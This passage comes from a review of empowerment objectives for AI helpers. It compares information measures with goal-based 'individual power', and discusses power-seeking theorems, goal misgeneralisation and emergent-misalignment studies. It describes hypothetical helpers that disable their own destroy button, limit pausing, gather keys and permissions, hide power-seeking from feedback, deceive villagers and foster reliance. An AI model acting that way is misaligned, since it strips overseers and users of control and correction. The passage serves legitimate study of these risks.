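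When the switches work, the person can flip any of the seven or leave the board alone, so each move has eight distinguishable results. Three moves give 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or log₂ 512 = 9 bits. When the rooms are open, the person can enter one of the four rooms on the first, second or third move, or stay in the hall. That gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible histories, or log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. A helper that maximises empowerment therefore turns on the switches, and the person can't reach any of the rooms.

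Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measure empowerment over the whole history. Klyubin and colleagues' original version uses only the final state, but it ranks the two arrangements in the same order, because the person can leave the board in 64 different patterns (6 bits) but can end up in only five places (about 2.3 bits). Under the whole-history measure, two switches are enough to produce this ranking, since three moves allow 27 histories with the switches and 13 in the other arrangement.

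This failure happens only when some limit forces the helper to choose between turning on the switches and opening the rooms. Without one, a sensible helper would do both. Such limits are common, since a screen can hold only a limited number of buttons and people have limited time.

According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, nobody in the example cares about the switches because human goals are few and coarse compared with the world. People care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. When a helper's model of the world is more detailed, it includes more useless things to control, such as the error messages in Song and colleagues' customer-service test.

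All of this concerns the maximised measure, but many recent helpers use effective empowerment, for which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' equations give a different result. Suppose a person wants to enter one of four rooms, and each is equally likely to be the one they want. If the rooms are blocked, the person keeps trying but nothing changes, whichever room they want, so their effective empowerment is 0 bits. If the rooms are open, they walk straight into the one they want, and their effective empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A helper that maximised effective empowerment would therefore open the rooms.

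Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that the switchboard problem also applies to ESR, the effective-empowerment method from 2024. According to their own figures, that is true only if the user plays with the switches, as some people would. Someone who gives up on the room and makes just one random choice among the seven switches and doing nothing generates 3 bits, more than the 2 bits for reaching the right room. Effective empowerment rewards variety in behaviour, so if the person wants the same room every time, the helper has no reason to open that room.

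Effective empowerment does get the other example wrong. A person has two possible goals and a button for each. When the wiring is correct, pressing a button achieves its goal 90% of the time and otherwise leads to a failure that is the same for both buttons. Then someone crosses the wires, so that each button produces the other's result, and the person's success rate falls from 90% to zero. But 90% of the time the outcome still shows which button the person pressed, and the other 10% of the time it shows nothing, so the information is 0.9 × 1 bit = 0.9 bits in both cases.

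Most people would notice the crossed wires, press the other button, and succeed 90% of the time again. The example describes someone who hasn't worked out the wiring, or who faces a system too complicated to work out, like the encrypting box. Reddy, Levine and Dragan had encountered the same problem in 2022 with shuffled keyboard controls. To fix it, they added a reward for commands closely tied to the situation, assuming that people act more erratically when the controls make no sense.

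The table includes *goal revelation*, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' term for how much, in bits, an onlooker could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. The person in each row simply pursues a goal, and all goals are equally likely.

| Arrangement | Empowerment | Effective empowerment | Goal revelation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches work, rooms blocked | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
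| Rooms open, switches frozen | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 100% |
| Buttons wired correctly | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits | 90% |
| Buttons crossed | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits | 0% |

None of the three information measures distinguishes between the last two rows. They depend on whether different actions lead to different results, and crossing the wires doesn't change that.

### Counting attainable goals

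The obvious fix is to include goals in the measure. Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed an early version of individual power, then called "ICCEA power", in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. The current version, in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, draws on the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be.

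A goal, g, is any condition the person might want the world to meet, such as "the soup is ready". For each goal, the helper calculates the person's capability, C, in the current state s:

- If the goal already holds in s, C(s, g) = 1.
- If the episode has ended without the goal, C(s, g) = 0.
- Otherwise, C(s, g) = γ × the expected value of C(s′, g), where s′ is the next state.

The helper predicts what might happen next using a model of how the person would act if g were their goal. The person's capability for g is the probability that they would reach it, reduced a little for each step it takes. With γ = 0.99, a goal the person is certain to reach in three steps has a capability of 0.97.

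Individual power combines these capabilities over the whole list of possible goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The helper doesn't try to find out which goal the person has. It also gains nothing directly by changing that goal, because the sum covers all possible goals. This removes one incentive for manipulation but doesn't penalise it.

Heitzig and Potham derived the formula from a set of axioms. Under these axioms, no goal counts for more than another, and adding a goal the person can't reach doesn't change their power. If two parts of someone's life don't affect each other, their total power is the sum of their power in each. The most consequential axiom is that reliability matters. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than one who can choose between two coin tosses, even if the tosses could lead to four different outcomes.

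These axioms, together with some technical conditions, require ζ to be greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham recommend 2, partly because complete control over k outcomes then scores log₂ k and pure chance scores −log₂ k. They say they chose the formula for C more pragmatically, as the simplest one that met their conditions.

The doors from the earlier examples show the difference this makes. As before, a faulty door leads to the wrong exit half the time. The figures don't account for delay, and only the exits count as goals.

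| Doors | Empowerment | Individual power (ζ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Four reliable | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Eight reliable | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Four faulty | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Eight faulty | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Four leading to random exits | 0 bits | −2 bits |

If a person has four faulty doors, repairing them adds as much to empowerment as unlocking four more faulty ones. But a helper that maximises individual power gains two bits from the repairs and one from the extra doors. In the full version, the person's present situation always counts as a goal already reached, so the score never falls below zero.

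Individual power also gives the right answer in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' two examples. It is lowest when the switches work or the wires are crossed, because the person can't reach any goal, and it rises to 2 bits when the rooms are open.

The preference for reliability can lead a helper to choose an option that gives a person a lower overall chance of success. Suppose a person is equally likely to have either of two goals, and the helper can either give them a 60% chance of reaching whichever one they have or make one goal certain and the other impossible. The first option succeeds 60% of the time and the second only 50%. But with ζ = 2, the first scores log₂ (0.36 + 0.36), or about −0.47 bits, and the second scores log₂ 1 = 0, so a helper that maximised individual power would choose the second. Setting ζ to 1 would avoid this but break the reliability axiom.

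### How far the measures disagree in practice

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that the measures always fall in a fixed order:

floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ effective empowerment ≤ empowerment

If no outcome satisfies two goals at once and people reliably get what they are after, an onlooker can usually tell from the result what they wanted. High individual power therefore guarantees a minimum amount of goal revelation. For four equally likely goals that the person reaches 90% of the time, this minimum is about 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. Goal revelation can't exceed effective empowerment, because a goal can affect the world only through what the person does. Effective empowerment, in turn, can't exceed the highest empowerment possible under any behaviour.

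The proof does not establish the converse. Any of the information measures can be high while the floor is zero, as with the crossed buttons. Raising empowerment therefore doesn't guarantee any ability to reach goals, even though a helper that raises individual power does guarantee some empowerment.

To see how often this matters, they simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, the person had eight actions. Each action led to one of five outcomes with random probabilities, and each outcome was a possible goal. The person always took the action most likely to reach their goal.

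The order held in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. In 57.8% of environments, the same state out of the 50 had both the highest empowerment and the highest goal revelation. The floor here ranks states exactly as individual power does, and the state with the highest floor also had the highest goal revelation in 41.8% of environments.

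Two random picks from 50 states would agree only 2% of the time, far less often than in the coin flip to which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this result. When two measures chose different states, the state chosen by one usually ranked near the top on the other. The state with the highest floor ranked, on average, above about 96% of the others for goal revelation. Empowerment and the floor ranked pairs of states in the same order about 79% of the time.

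So in ordinary conditions, a helper that maximised the wrong measure would often do nearly as well. But these conditions were favourable, because every outcome was something the person might want and no wires were crossed. Agreement also fell as the environments grew larger, and real environments have far more than five outcomes and eight actions.

### How many options to offer

People make mistakes, and a long list of options gives them more chances to choose badly. Empowerment doesn't account for this, so a helper that maximises it will offer as many distinct options as it can. Individual power accounts for mistakes because it includes a model of how the person behaves.

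Suppose a menu has k options, each of which satisfies a different goal, and the person wants one of them. A common model of imperfect choice gives the probability that they pick the right one as

e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

Here β measures how well the person chooses (it has nothing to do with Cannell's β). At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β rises they make fewer mistakes. Heitzig and Potham show that individual power is highest when the menu has about

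k ≈ (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

options. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19.

| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | Individual power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |

A limit of this kind is better than offering everything, but 19 options still seems like a lot for someone who will pick the wrong one nearly half the time. Better choosers, who have a higher β, wouldn't do any better, because the recommended menu grows so quickly with β that the chance of a right choice settles at about 50%. The recommended menus are this long because a shorter menu, though easier to use, leaves out more of the things people might want.

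A designer can shift the balance by raising ζ. At ζ = 3, the menu shrinks to nine or ten options, and the person gets the right one about 70% of the time. At ζ = 1, the formula sets no limit. The result therefore depends heavily on ζ, but the axioms require only that ζ be greater than 1.

### The model and the list

Individual power requires two things that the information measures do not. The first is the model of how the person would act for each possible goal. The person doesn't have most of these goals, so the helper can't learn how they would pursue them just by watching. All the guarantees apply to the modelled person, and they hold for the real person only to the extent that the model is accurate.

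If the helper in the menu example believes that β is 5 when it is 3, it will offer about 147 options instead of 19, and the person will pick the right one only 12% of the time. Heitzig and Potham warn that a helper's model, especially of human behaviour, could become convenient but inaccurate. A helper that thinks people are more capable than they are will think it has already empowered them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest checking on real users by monitoring a separate statistic that operators could compute from interaction logs.

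Calculating individual power also requires a list of possible goals, all counted equally. If the list contains 20 kinds of coffee and one entry for tea, the helper will put far more effort into coffee. The designer can change the helper's priorities just by dividing one goal more finely than another.

In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham consider replacing the separate list of goals by treating every possible state, or every possible sequence of future states, as a goal. The designer then no longer has to choose the goals, but the switchboard problem returns. If every state counts, the person in the hall can reach 64 goals when the switches work (6 bits) and only five when the rooms are open (about 2.3 bits), so the helper turns on the switches again. Individual power avoided that mistake only because someone had left the switch patterns off the list. Its advantage over empowerment depends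 on the list reflecting what people care about, and disappears when the list includes everything.

A helper might also exploit the list of possible goals. Adding unreachable goals doesn't affect the score, but adding easy ones raises it. A person with four reliable doors has 2 bits of power. If the list gains four more goals that are bound to come true anyway, the score rises to 3 bits, although the person can't do anything new. A helper that can influence the list, for example by helping to collect the data from which it learns possible goals, could therefore raise its score without helping anyone. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge this problem and have announced a companion paper that will propose a fix, but they do not appear to have published it by early December 2026.

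Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the helper weights each goal by how likely the person is to have it and updates the weights as it learns more. Adding goals that nobody is likely to have would then make little difference, because they would get little weight. A designer could also set how quickly the helper learns, making it more like an empowering helper at one extreme and more like a conventional assistant at the other.

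Such a helper would no longer be goal-agnostic, and it could infer the wrong goal, as sometimes happened in the grid that Du and colleagues used. Keeping some weight on every goal on its list would make such errors less harmful, but wouldn't help if the agent's actual goal were missing from the list.

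## Could a helper that raises a person's power end up taking power for itself?

Even after a designer has settled on a measure of power and a sensible list of goals, many ways of raising the score would give the helper more control. The helper might gather resources because it needs them to help. Training might teach it to raise power without specifying whose power. Or it might give people power that lasts only as long as the helper keeps running.

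### Power as a means of helping

A helper with a budget, a robot arm and the keys to the building can do more to increase a person's power than a helper without them, so it has a reason to acquire power itself. This is instrumental convergence applied to the helper instead of the user.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a theorem by counting possible goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives the simplest version of the count, based on the video game *Pac-Man*. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it, but if it goes right, it can reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the player values one of these three outcomes at 10, another at 5 and the other at 0, but we don't know which is which.

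| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Death ranks first in two of the six orders, and an outcome that requires survival ranks first in the other four. Survival is favoured more often because it leads to more outcomes, any of which might be the player's favourite, so the result doesn't depend on the player fearing death.

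The theorem extends this to larger worlds. It covers agents that maximise their average reward in the long run. Any reward function can be turned into other versions by rearranging which states get which rewards. If going right and going left lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, and each outcome on the left has its own counterpart on the right, then going right is best in at least as many versions as going left. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, so avoiding it is best in most versions.

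Turner and colleagues also define an agent's power in a state s:

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent could collect from s onwards, with later rewards discounted by γ. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect, and E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. A shutdown state then has a power of ½. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of ⅔, which is the average of the larger of two such numbers.

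Real agents don't choose perfectly, so Turner and Tadepalli replaced perfect choice with a weaker condition called *retargetability*. A way of making decisions is retargetable if any setting that leads to death can be turned into one that leads to survival by swapping its parts around. A player that reads a number from 1 to 6 and walks into the ghost only on a 1 meets this condition, but a player that always walks into the ghost doesn't. If each setting that leads to death has at least n variants of its own that lead to survival, settings that lead to survival outnumber those that lead to death by at least n to one. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, because designers can direct a useful method at many tasks.

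Neither theorem proves that an agent would take power from anyone else. Turner and colleagues only conjecture this about agents with long horizons, and say they don't yet understand when seeking power disempowers others. In the same discussion, they cite Du and colleagues, among others, as evidence that maximising human empowerment produces helpful behaviour.

### What the critics dispute

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this is enough to support an argument for catastrophe. Such an argument has to show that agents would pursue power even if doing so permanently disempowered humanity. Money would help most people get what they want, yet few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Thorstad thinks the theorems support only weaker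 claims, such as that agents will avoid shutdown.

Even that claim depends on how the designer defines the states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large closed network of states where the agent only does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, counting states favours going there. So if the theorem predicts behaviour, designers can easily make agents harmless by adding a Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, we can't learn much from counting states about whether it would avoid shutdown either.

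Thorstad also objects that agents act on the values they have, not on rearranged versions of them. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have ended up with those numbers swapped. Listing more crimes they might have committed doesn't make them more likely to commit one. Training, like upbringing, selects some values over others.

This objection matters a great deal here because a designer who trains a helper to raise human power has chosen one reward function on purpose. A count of all the others is therefore little help in predicting what the helper will do. The count becomes relevant again if training fails to produce the intended goal.

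*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a limited version of the original claim. An agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose one situation over another if the first lets it do everything the second does and more. If the first situation widens its options in every direction, the agent would even take some risk to get there. But real choices usually open some futures and close others, and Tarsney proves that in such cases no ranking of options by power can always predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose.

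For example, suppose there are three possible outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can rule out any one of them, which leaves the other two equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 60%, which leaves 20% for each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome does better in the first situation, where its chance of success is 100% rather than 80%. An agent that wants only one outcome does better in the second, where its chance is 60% rather than 50%. We can't say which situation gives the agent more useful power without knowing what it wants.

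The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of the kind Tarsney considers would prefer anything else to it, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. The argument is therefore more predictive for an agent with a real chance of dominating everyone than for one with rivals of similar strength.

### When the goal is someone else's power

A helper that pursues human power would rate permanently disempowering the people it serves as about the worst outcome possible. Thorstad asks for a reason to expect an agent to make such a sacrifice, and that reason is harder to give for this helper than for an agent that makes paperclips. But the person who doesn't rob the bank holds back because of values unrelated to money. A helper with a single objective has no other values, so its restraint depends entirely on whether its measure of power captures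 the loss to those people.

One agent can sometimes gain power without another losing any. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each would accept any topping another proposed. Each of them then has complete control over the pizza, but not at anyone else's expense. In the same way, a helper could acquire computers or money without reducing the power of the people it serves. Heitzig and Potham's objective, in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, has no term for the helper's own power, so it doesn't discourage this.

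Even when control is scarce, a person's measured empowerment can rise while control passes to the helper. Suppose a person can open four doors with their own keys. If they hand over the keys, the helper can use them to gain access to four more doors, and it will then open whichever of the eight the person points to. The person's empowerment rises from 2 bits to 3, but the helper now controls every door, including the four that the person used to open alone.

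The score goes up because both empowerment and individual power treat the helper's behaviour as fixed. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' formulas, for example, the helper's policy is a fixed part of the world in which the person acts. A helper that always obeys is therefore counted like any other reliable part of that world, such as a door that always opens.

Oberman defines a person's power as what the person can still guarantee whatever the other party does. The definition draws on the republican idea that people are unfree while they are subject to someone else's arbitrary will, even if that will is never exercised. Oberman applies it only to an AI that gives advice. If it were applied to the keys, the transfer would count as a fall from four exits to none, because the person can't get out if the helper refuses.

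A helper's power can also grow as a by-product of honest help. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a helper that does research and tells the user everything it finds. If only the helper can understand some of the findings, the research may add more to its power than to the user's. Heitzig and Potham doubt that this is a problem as long as human power rises too. But a growing gap in power makes it harder for people to check what the helper is doing and makes any later fault in the helper more dangerous.

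### Learning the wrong owner

All of this assumes that the helper will pursue the objective its designer wrote, which training doesn't guarantee. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines *goal misgeneralisation* as a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

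*CoinRun* (2023) defines misgeneralisation formally. An agent misgeneralises if its behaviour maximises both the intended reward, R, and another reward, R′, in the training environments, but only R′ in the new ones. Its behaviour during training doesn't show which reward it has learned to pursue.

For an empowering helper, R could be the user's power and R′ the helper's own. Suppose the helper and the user share the same doors throughout training. Each door the helper unlocks gives both of them another exit, so a helper that had learned to widen its own options would earn the same reward as one that had learned to widen the user's. These two kinds of helper would behave differently only when the user and the helper could not both use something, such as a lift with room for one. Helpers that share a small grid or a kitchen with their users are quite likely to train under such conditions.

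A helper that made this mistake would have a more direct motive for taking power than the theorems describe. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) analyses an idealised learning agent whose objective includes a bonus for its own empowerment. Such an agent seeks more control both as an end in itself and as a means to its other goals.

Feedback might not stop a helper from taking power for itself. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that seeking power often leads to results that people reward. Penalising power-seeking whenever someone notices it could then teach a system to do it discreetly. A helper that quietly accumulated passwords and permissions would often be more useful than one that didn't, so its users would probably rate it highly.

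Thorstad expects this kind of error to become rarer as systems train on a wider range of situations. GPT-4o replied, when asked, that collecting keys and leaving the chests shut would defeat the purpose of the game. But a model can correctly identify the behaviour people want and still behave differently after further training. Experiments with language models suggest that a small amount of training can be enough to cause this.

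### How far a narrow lesson spreads

In *emergent misalignment*, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts behaving badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by training models to write insecure code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect by training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial material, which raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Shifting the model's internal activity in a direction that represented honesty in the original model lowered the share to between 20.8% and 24.2%, so the model had apparently kept its representation of honesty while behaving less honestly.

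*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that this kind of training makes use of a character already present in the model. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity common to four unrelated kinds of bad training data. Removing this pattern throughout training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had received no such training raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

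The spread is uneven, however. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment varied widely between test questions, and that the model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted these differences. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers on the main test after being trained on examples of cheating at coding tasks, although an internal feature that the paper associates with a "toxic persona" became more active.

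The percentages also depend on how the answers are scored. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold, and that the rate doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The paper's benchmark tracks eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and compares each type of harmful training with a matched harmless one. Researchers still disagree about why the effect spreads so widely.

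These results give reason to doubt that a model will learn only what its designers intended. They are weaker evidence that a helper trained to raise one person's power will learn to raise power in general, because the models in these experiments learned from harmful examples and an empowering helper learns from helpful ones. If training does bring out a character the model already has, helpful examples might bring out a considerate one. In the original experiments, the broad misalignment largely disappeared when the same insecure code appeared as material for a security course, so the apparent purpose of the examples seems to matter a lot.

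Nobody appears to have directly tested whether models trained to empower people become more inclined to seek power themselves. The closest case is the coding helper in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, but its training gave it little opportunity to learn to increase its own power instead of the user's, because it never had to choose between the two.

A better test would use an agent trained over many steps, with access to accounts, files and money. Researchers could make it choose between giving the user a password and keeping it, and compare its choices with those of the same model before training. A helper that had learned to raise the user's power would hand over the password even when keeping it would make its own work easier.

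### Power that lasts only while the helper runs

A helper that learns exactly the right objective can still leave people unable to manage without it. Heitzig and Potham examine what such a helper would do if its user could switch it off.

In the model, the user has y bits of power while the helper is active and x bits while it isn't, so the helper adds d = y − x bits. The user has a button that pauses the helper and another that destroys it, and the helper decides which buttons work. The possible goals include pausing and destroying the helper, so each working button adds one bit to the user's power. At each step, the helper expects the user to have it paused with probability p and to destroy it with probability q.

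The helper therefore gains one bit by leaving the pause button connected but loses d bits whenever the user has it paused. When x and y are large, Heitzig and Potham find that it will leave the pause button connected rather than disconnect both buttons if

p × γ × d < 1

where γ is the weight the helper gives to the next step relative to the present one. With γ = 0.99 and help worth 10 bits, the helper allows pausing if it expects the user to have it paused less than about 10% of the time. In their simulation with y = 100 and x = 90, the limit was about one step in 11.

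The helper accepts much less risk from the destroy button, because destruction makes the loss permanent. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, with the same values and p = 5%, the helper keeps that button connected only if the chance that the user presses it is below about one in 1,000 at each step. They conclude that the helper will usually allow itself to be paused but prevent its own destruction.

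Even this seems too optimistic about pausing. According to the objective defined in the same paper, a step on which the user has I bits of power incurs a penalty of 2^(−ξηI). The two parameters ξ and η control how strongly the helper avoids leaving any person, or any period of time, with little power. The proof instead uses I^(−ξη), which treats a loss of 10 bits out of 100 as much less serious. With the penalty as defined, the same calculation gives

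p × γ < (2^(ξη) − 1) / (2^(ξηd) − 1)

The two conditions agree only when ξη is close to zero. The table compares them for ξη = 1 and γ = 0.99.

| Value of the help (d) | Most pausing allowed, published condition | Most pausing allowed, objective as defined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | Any amount | Any amount |
| 2 bits | 51% of steps | 34% of steps |
| 10 bits | 10% of steps | 0.1% of steps |
| 50 bits | 2% of steps | Practically none |

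On either calculation, the more people rely on the helper, the less incentive it has to let them pause it. The helper allows pausing only because someone put "pause the helper" on the list of goals. Without that goal, the pause button would add nothing to the user's score, and the helper would have no reason to keep the button connected.

The objective does little to stop people from relying more on the helper. The helper's score depends on how much power people have while it runs, and x matters only to the extent that the helper expects to be off. Suppose it does all of someone's calculations, which raises y by one bit, but the person loses practice, which lowers x by one bit. The score goes up, and d, the value of the help, rises by two bits. Liu and colleagues' trials, in which people solved fewer fraction problems after losing access to an AI, suggest that such a trade is realistic. As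 d rises, the helper becomes more inclined to disconnect the pause button, and a helper that expects never to be off has no reason to protect x.

### Reliance that grows with use

Oberman models how an AI that can only talk might still end up taking power for itself. Someone starts asking an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the person stops checking them, and a year later they can't find the way alone. Their goals haven't changed, but they have lost the habit of overruling the advice.

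In the model, ε is the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice, and it changes after every message:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η measures how strongly a message builds reliance, for example through flattery, and δ measures how quickly reliance fades. This η is unrelated to Heitzig and Potham's parameter. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, someone who starts with no reliance follows the advice about 60% of the time after ten messages and levels off at around 83%. A message can build reliance while recommending what the person was going to do anyway, so checking each piece of advice separately would not reveal the problem.

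Oberman's adviser earns reward for the user's approval in each round, and whether it gains more by building reliance depends on how long the relationship lasts. In one worked example, the adviser's best strategy is to answer normally in sessions of 15 rounds but to build reliance in sessions of 16. Resetting its memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance. A fixed cap on the adviser's influence limits how much the person can lose, but neither measure restores what the person has already lost.

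This result doesn't carry over directly to an empowering helper, because that helper has a different objective. Flattery alone wouldn't raise its score, but the person's reliance on it could if its measure of power counted everything the person can achieve by following its advice. Under Oberman's measure, reliance wouldn't raise the score, provided that the helper can recommend anything the person could have done alone.

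### Planning to fail

Heitzig and Potham propose making the helper plan as if it might stop working at any step. Suppose it can either do a job for someone or teach them to do it. Doing the job gives the person 6 bits of power while the helper runs and 1 bit if it fails. Teaching gives them 4 bits while the helper runs and 3 if it fails.

A helper that expects to run forever will do the job itself. With ξ = η = 1 and γ = 0.99, it switches to teaching once its assumed chance of permanent failure exceeds about one in 800 per step. Such a small chance is enough because the objective heavily penalises the long period with only 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham recommend assuming a failure rate above 1 − γ, which is one in 100 here, so their version would teach.

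The designer adds this failure rate to the helper's model of the world, and the helper can't lower it by making backups or guarding its power supply. If it could, the prospect of failure would give it another reason to protect itself. The paper still expects a helper with this objective to protect its own existence and functioning, and lists this among the likely benefits.

Another version has the helper plan as if it might become corrupted and start minimising people's power. This gives it a reason to avoid holding power, as well as a reason to teach. If the helper in the earlier example held all the keys and became corrupted, it could lock every door, so it would do better to leave the person with their own set. Of the remedies proposed so far, this one most directly discourages a helper from accumulating control. The paper reports no experiments with either version. A helper that assumed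 too high a rate of corruption might also refuse useful tools, so the designer would have to choose that rate carefully.

### An objective that counts human losses

Supporters of human-power objectives can reply that such an objective discourages a takeover, because the helper's score would fall if it seized control and left people with fewer attainable goals. This is a real advantage over an objective such as producing paperclips, which doesn't include human power. But the reply assumes that the helper has a correct model of people and a correct measure of power, and doesn't exploit any errors in them.

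As in the menu example, a helper that overestimates people will credit them with power they don't have, such as the ability to follow its research or press the pause button in time. Acting on a mistaken prediction can also make it true. If a helper predicts that someone will never again need to find their own way around, it may stop giving them the chance, and their sense of direction will fade.

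Even with a perfect model of people, the helper could take control in ways that raise the score. Holding someone's keys is one example. Heitzig and Potham identify another, in which the helper gives people false beliefs about one another. Suppose two fishing villages would both overfish if each knew what the other was planning. A helper that told each village the other was holding back might preserve the fish and leave both able to attain more goals. But it would be deciding what the villagers believe, and it would have to keep deceiving them for the arrangement to last. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for any gap between how people expect others to behave and how the helper expects them to behave.

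Even a good measure leaves something out, and a helper that searches hard for the highest score is likely to find actions that exploit the omission. Heitzig and Potham therefore use soft maximisation, in which the helper favours higher-scoring actions but doesn't always take the top one. This helps most when only a few extreme actions exploit the omission. It would do less to stop a helper from taking charge of someone's keys, because that ordinary action would score well almost every time.

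## What happens to bystanders when a helper empowers one person?

In the empowerment formula, a bystander counts only as part of the user's surroundings, so a helper can earn reward by pushing a box out of the user's way and into someone else's. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) set out to measure how often this happens. Earlier experiments had mostly paired one helper with one person, but assistive machines will often work in homes and hospitals, where other people are around.

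The paper is now titled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. It also has a fourth author, Zhang, and now includes a mathematical result and a larger set of experiments.

### Less power than with a reference helper

A claim that a helper has cost someone power needs a reference case. Yang and colleagues use a second, reference helper, which in their experiments acts at random. Write J_B(π) for the bystander's expected empowerment, added up over a whole episode, when the helper follows policy π. The helper disempowers the bystander if

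J_B(π) < J_B(π_ref)

By this definition, a bystander can be disempowered without losing any of the power they started with. Suppose a bystander starts with 1 bit of empowerment, and a random helper would have freed them by chance, raising it to 2 bits. A trained helper that leaves them at 1 bit has disempowered them.

A helper can disempower a bystander even when the bystander's goals don't conflict with the user's. The cause is *trade-off actions*, which raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's. Yang and colleagues prove that disempowerment emerges when a helper systematically chooses such actions more often than the reference helper would.

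To see why, let c(s, a) be the empowerment the bystander loses, now and later, if the helper takes action a once in state s and then goes back to acting like the reference. Leaving out discounting, the bystander's total loss is

J_B(π_ref) − J_B(π) = E Σ_t Σ_a [π(a | s_t) − π_ref(a | s_t)] × c(s_t, a)

The bracket shows how much more often the helper takes each action than the reference does, and E averages over the states the helper visits. If the helper shifts a total probability of η onto trade-off actions, and each leaves the bystander with at least δ fewer bits than the actions it replaces, the bystander loses at least η × δ bits.

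For example, a random helper with five actions makes a harmful push 20% of the time. A trained helper makes that push 80% of the time on each of three steps, so η = 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. If the bystander loses half a bit more from each push than from the alternatives, the total loss is 0.9 bits. The helper could make up for this by helping the bystander elsewhere, but its objective doesn't reward that. A single push can also cause a large loss if nobody can undo it, because c includes all the later steps on which the bystander is stuck.

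A helper can harm a bystander even when the harm doesn't benefit the user. In one layout that the researchers designed by hand for the first version of the paper, the user starts trapped in a corner. The helper frees them by pushing a box to the right, which shuts the bystander in a hallway. The user would have gained just as much if the helper had stepped aside and left the box alone, so training gave the helper no reason to prefer the harmless choice. The helper could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but it never did.

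### Three agents in a small grid

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, an open-source set of simulated worlds, for these tests. In the main experiments, each world is a five-by-five grid with walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and a helper. The user and the bystander each earn a point for reaching their own goal, and neither's reward depends on the other's. Both follow a fixed path-planning program. The helper learns by trial and error over about 1.25 million steps, divided into 50-step episodes.

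The researchers varied what the helper could do:

- One helper moves around the grid and can push boxes next to it.
- Another can pull boxes as well as push them.
- A third has no body and can move any box on the grid to a free neighbouring cell.
- The most powerful can do the same and can also freeze the bystander, which in the first version of the paper lasted four steps.

They also compared two helpers. One maximises the user's empowerment and can't see anyone's goal. The other can see the user's goal and maximises their chance of reaching it, so it represents goal inference that never guesses wrong.

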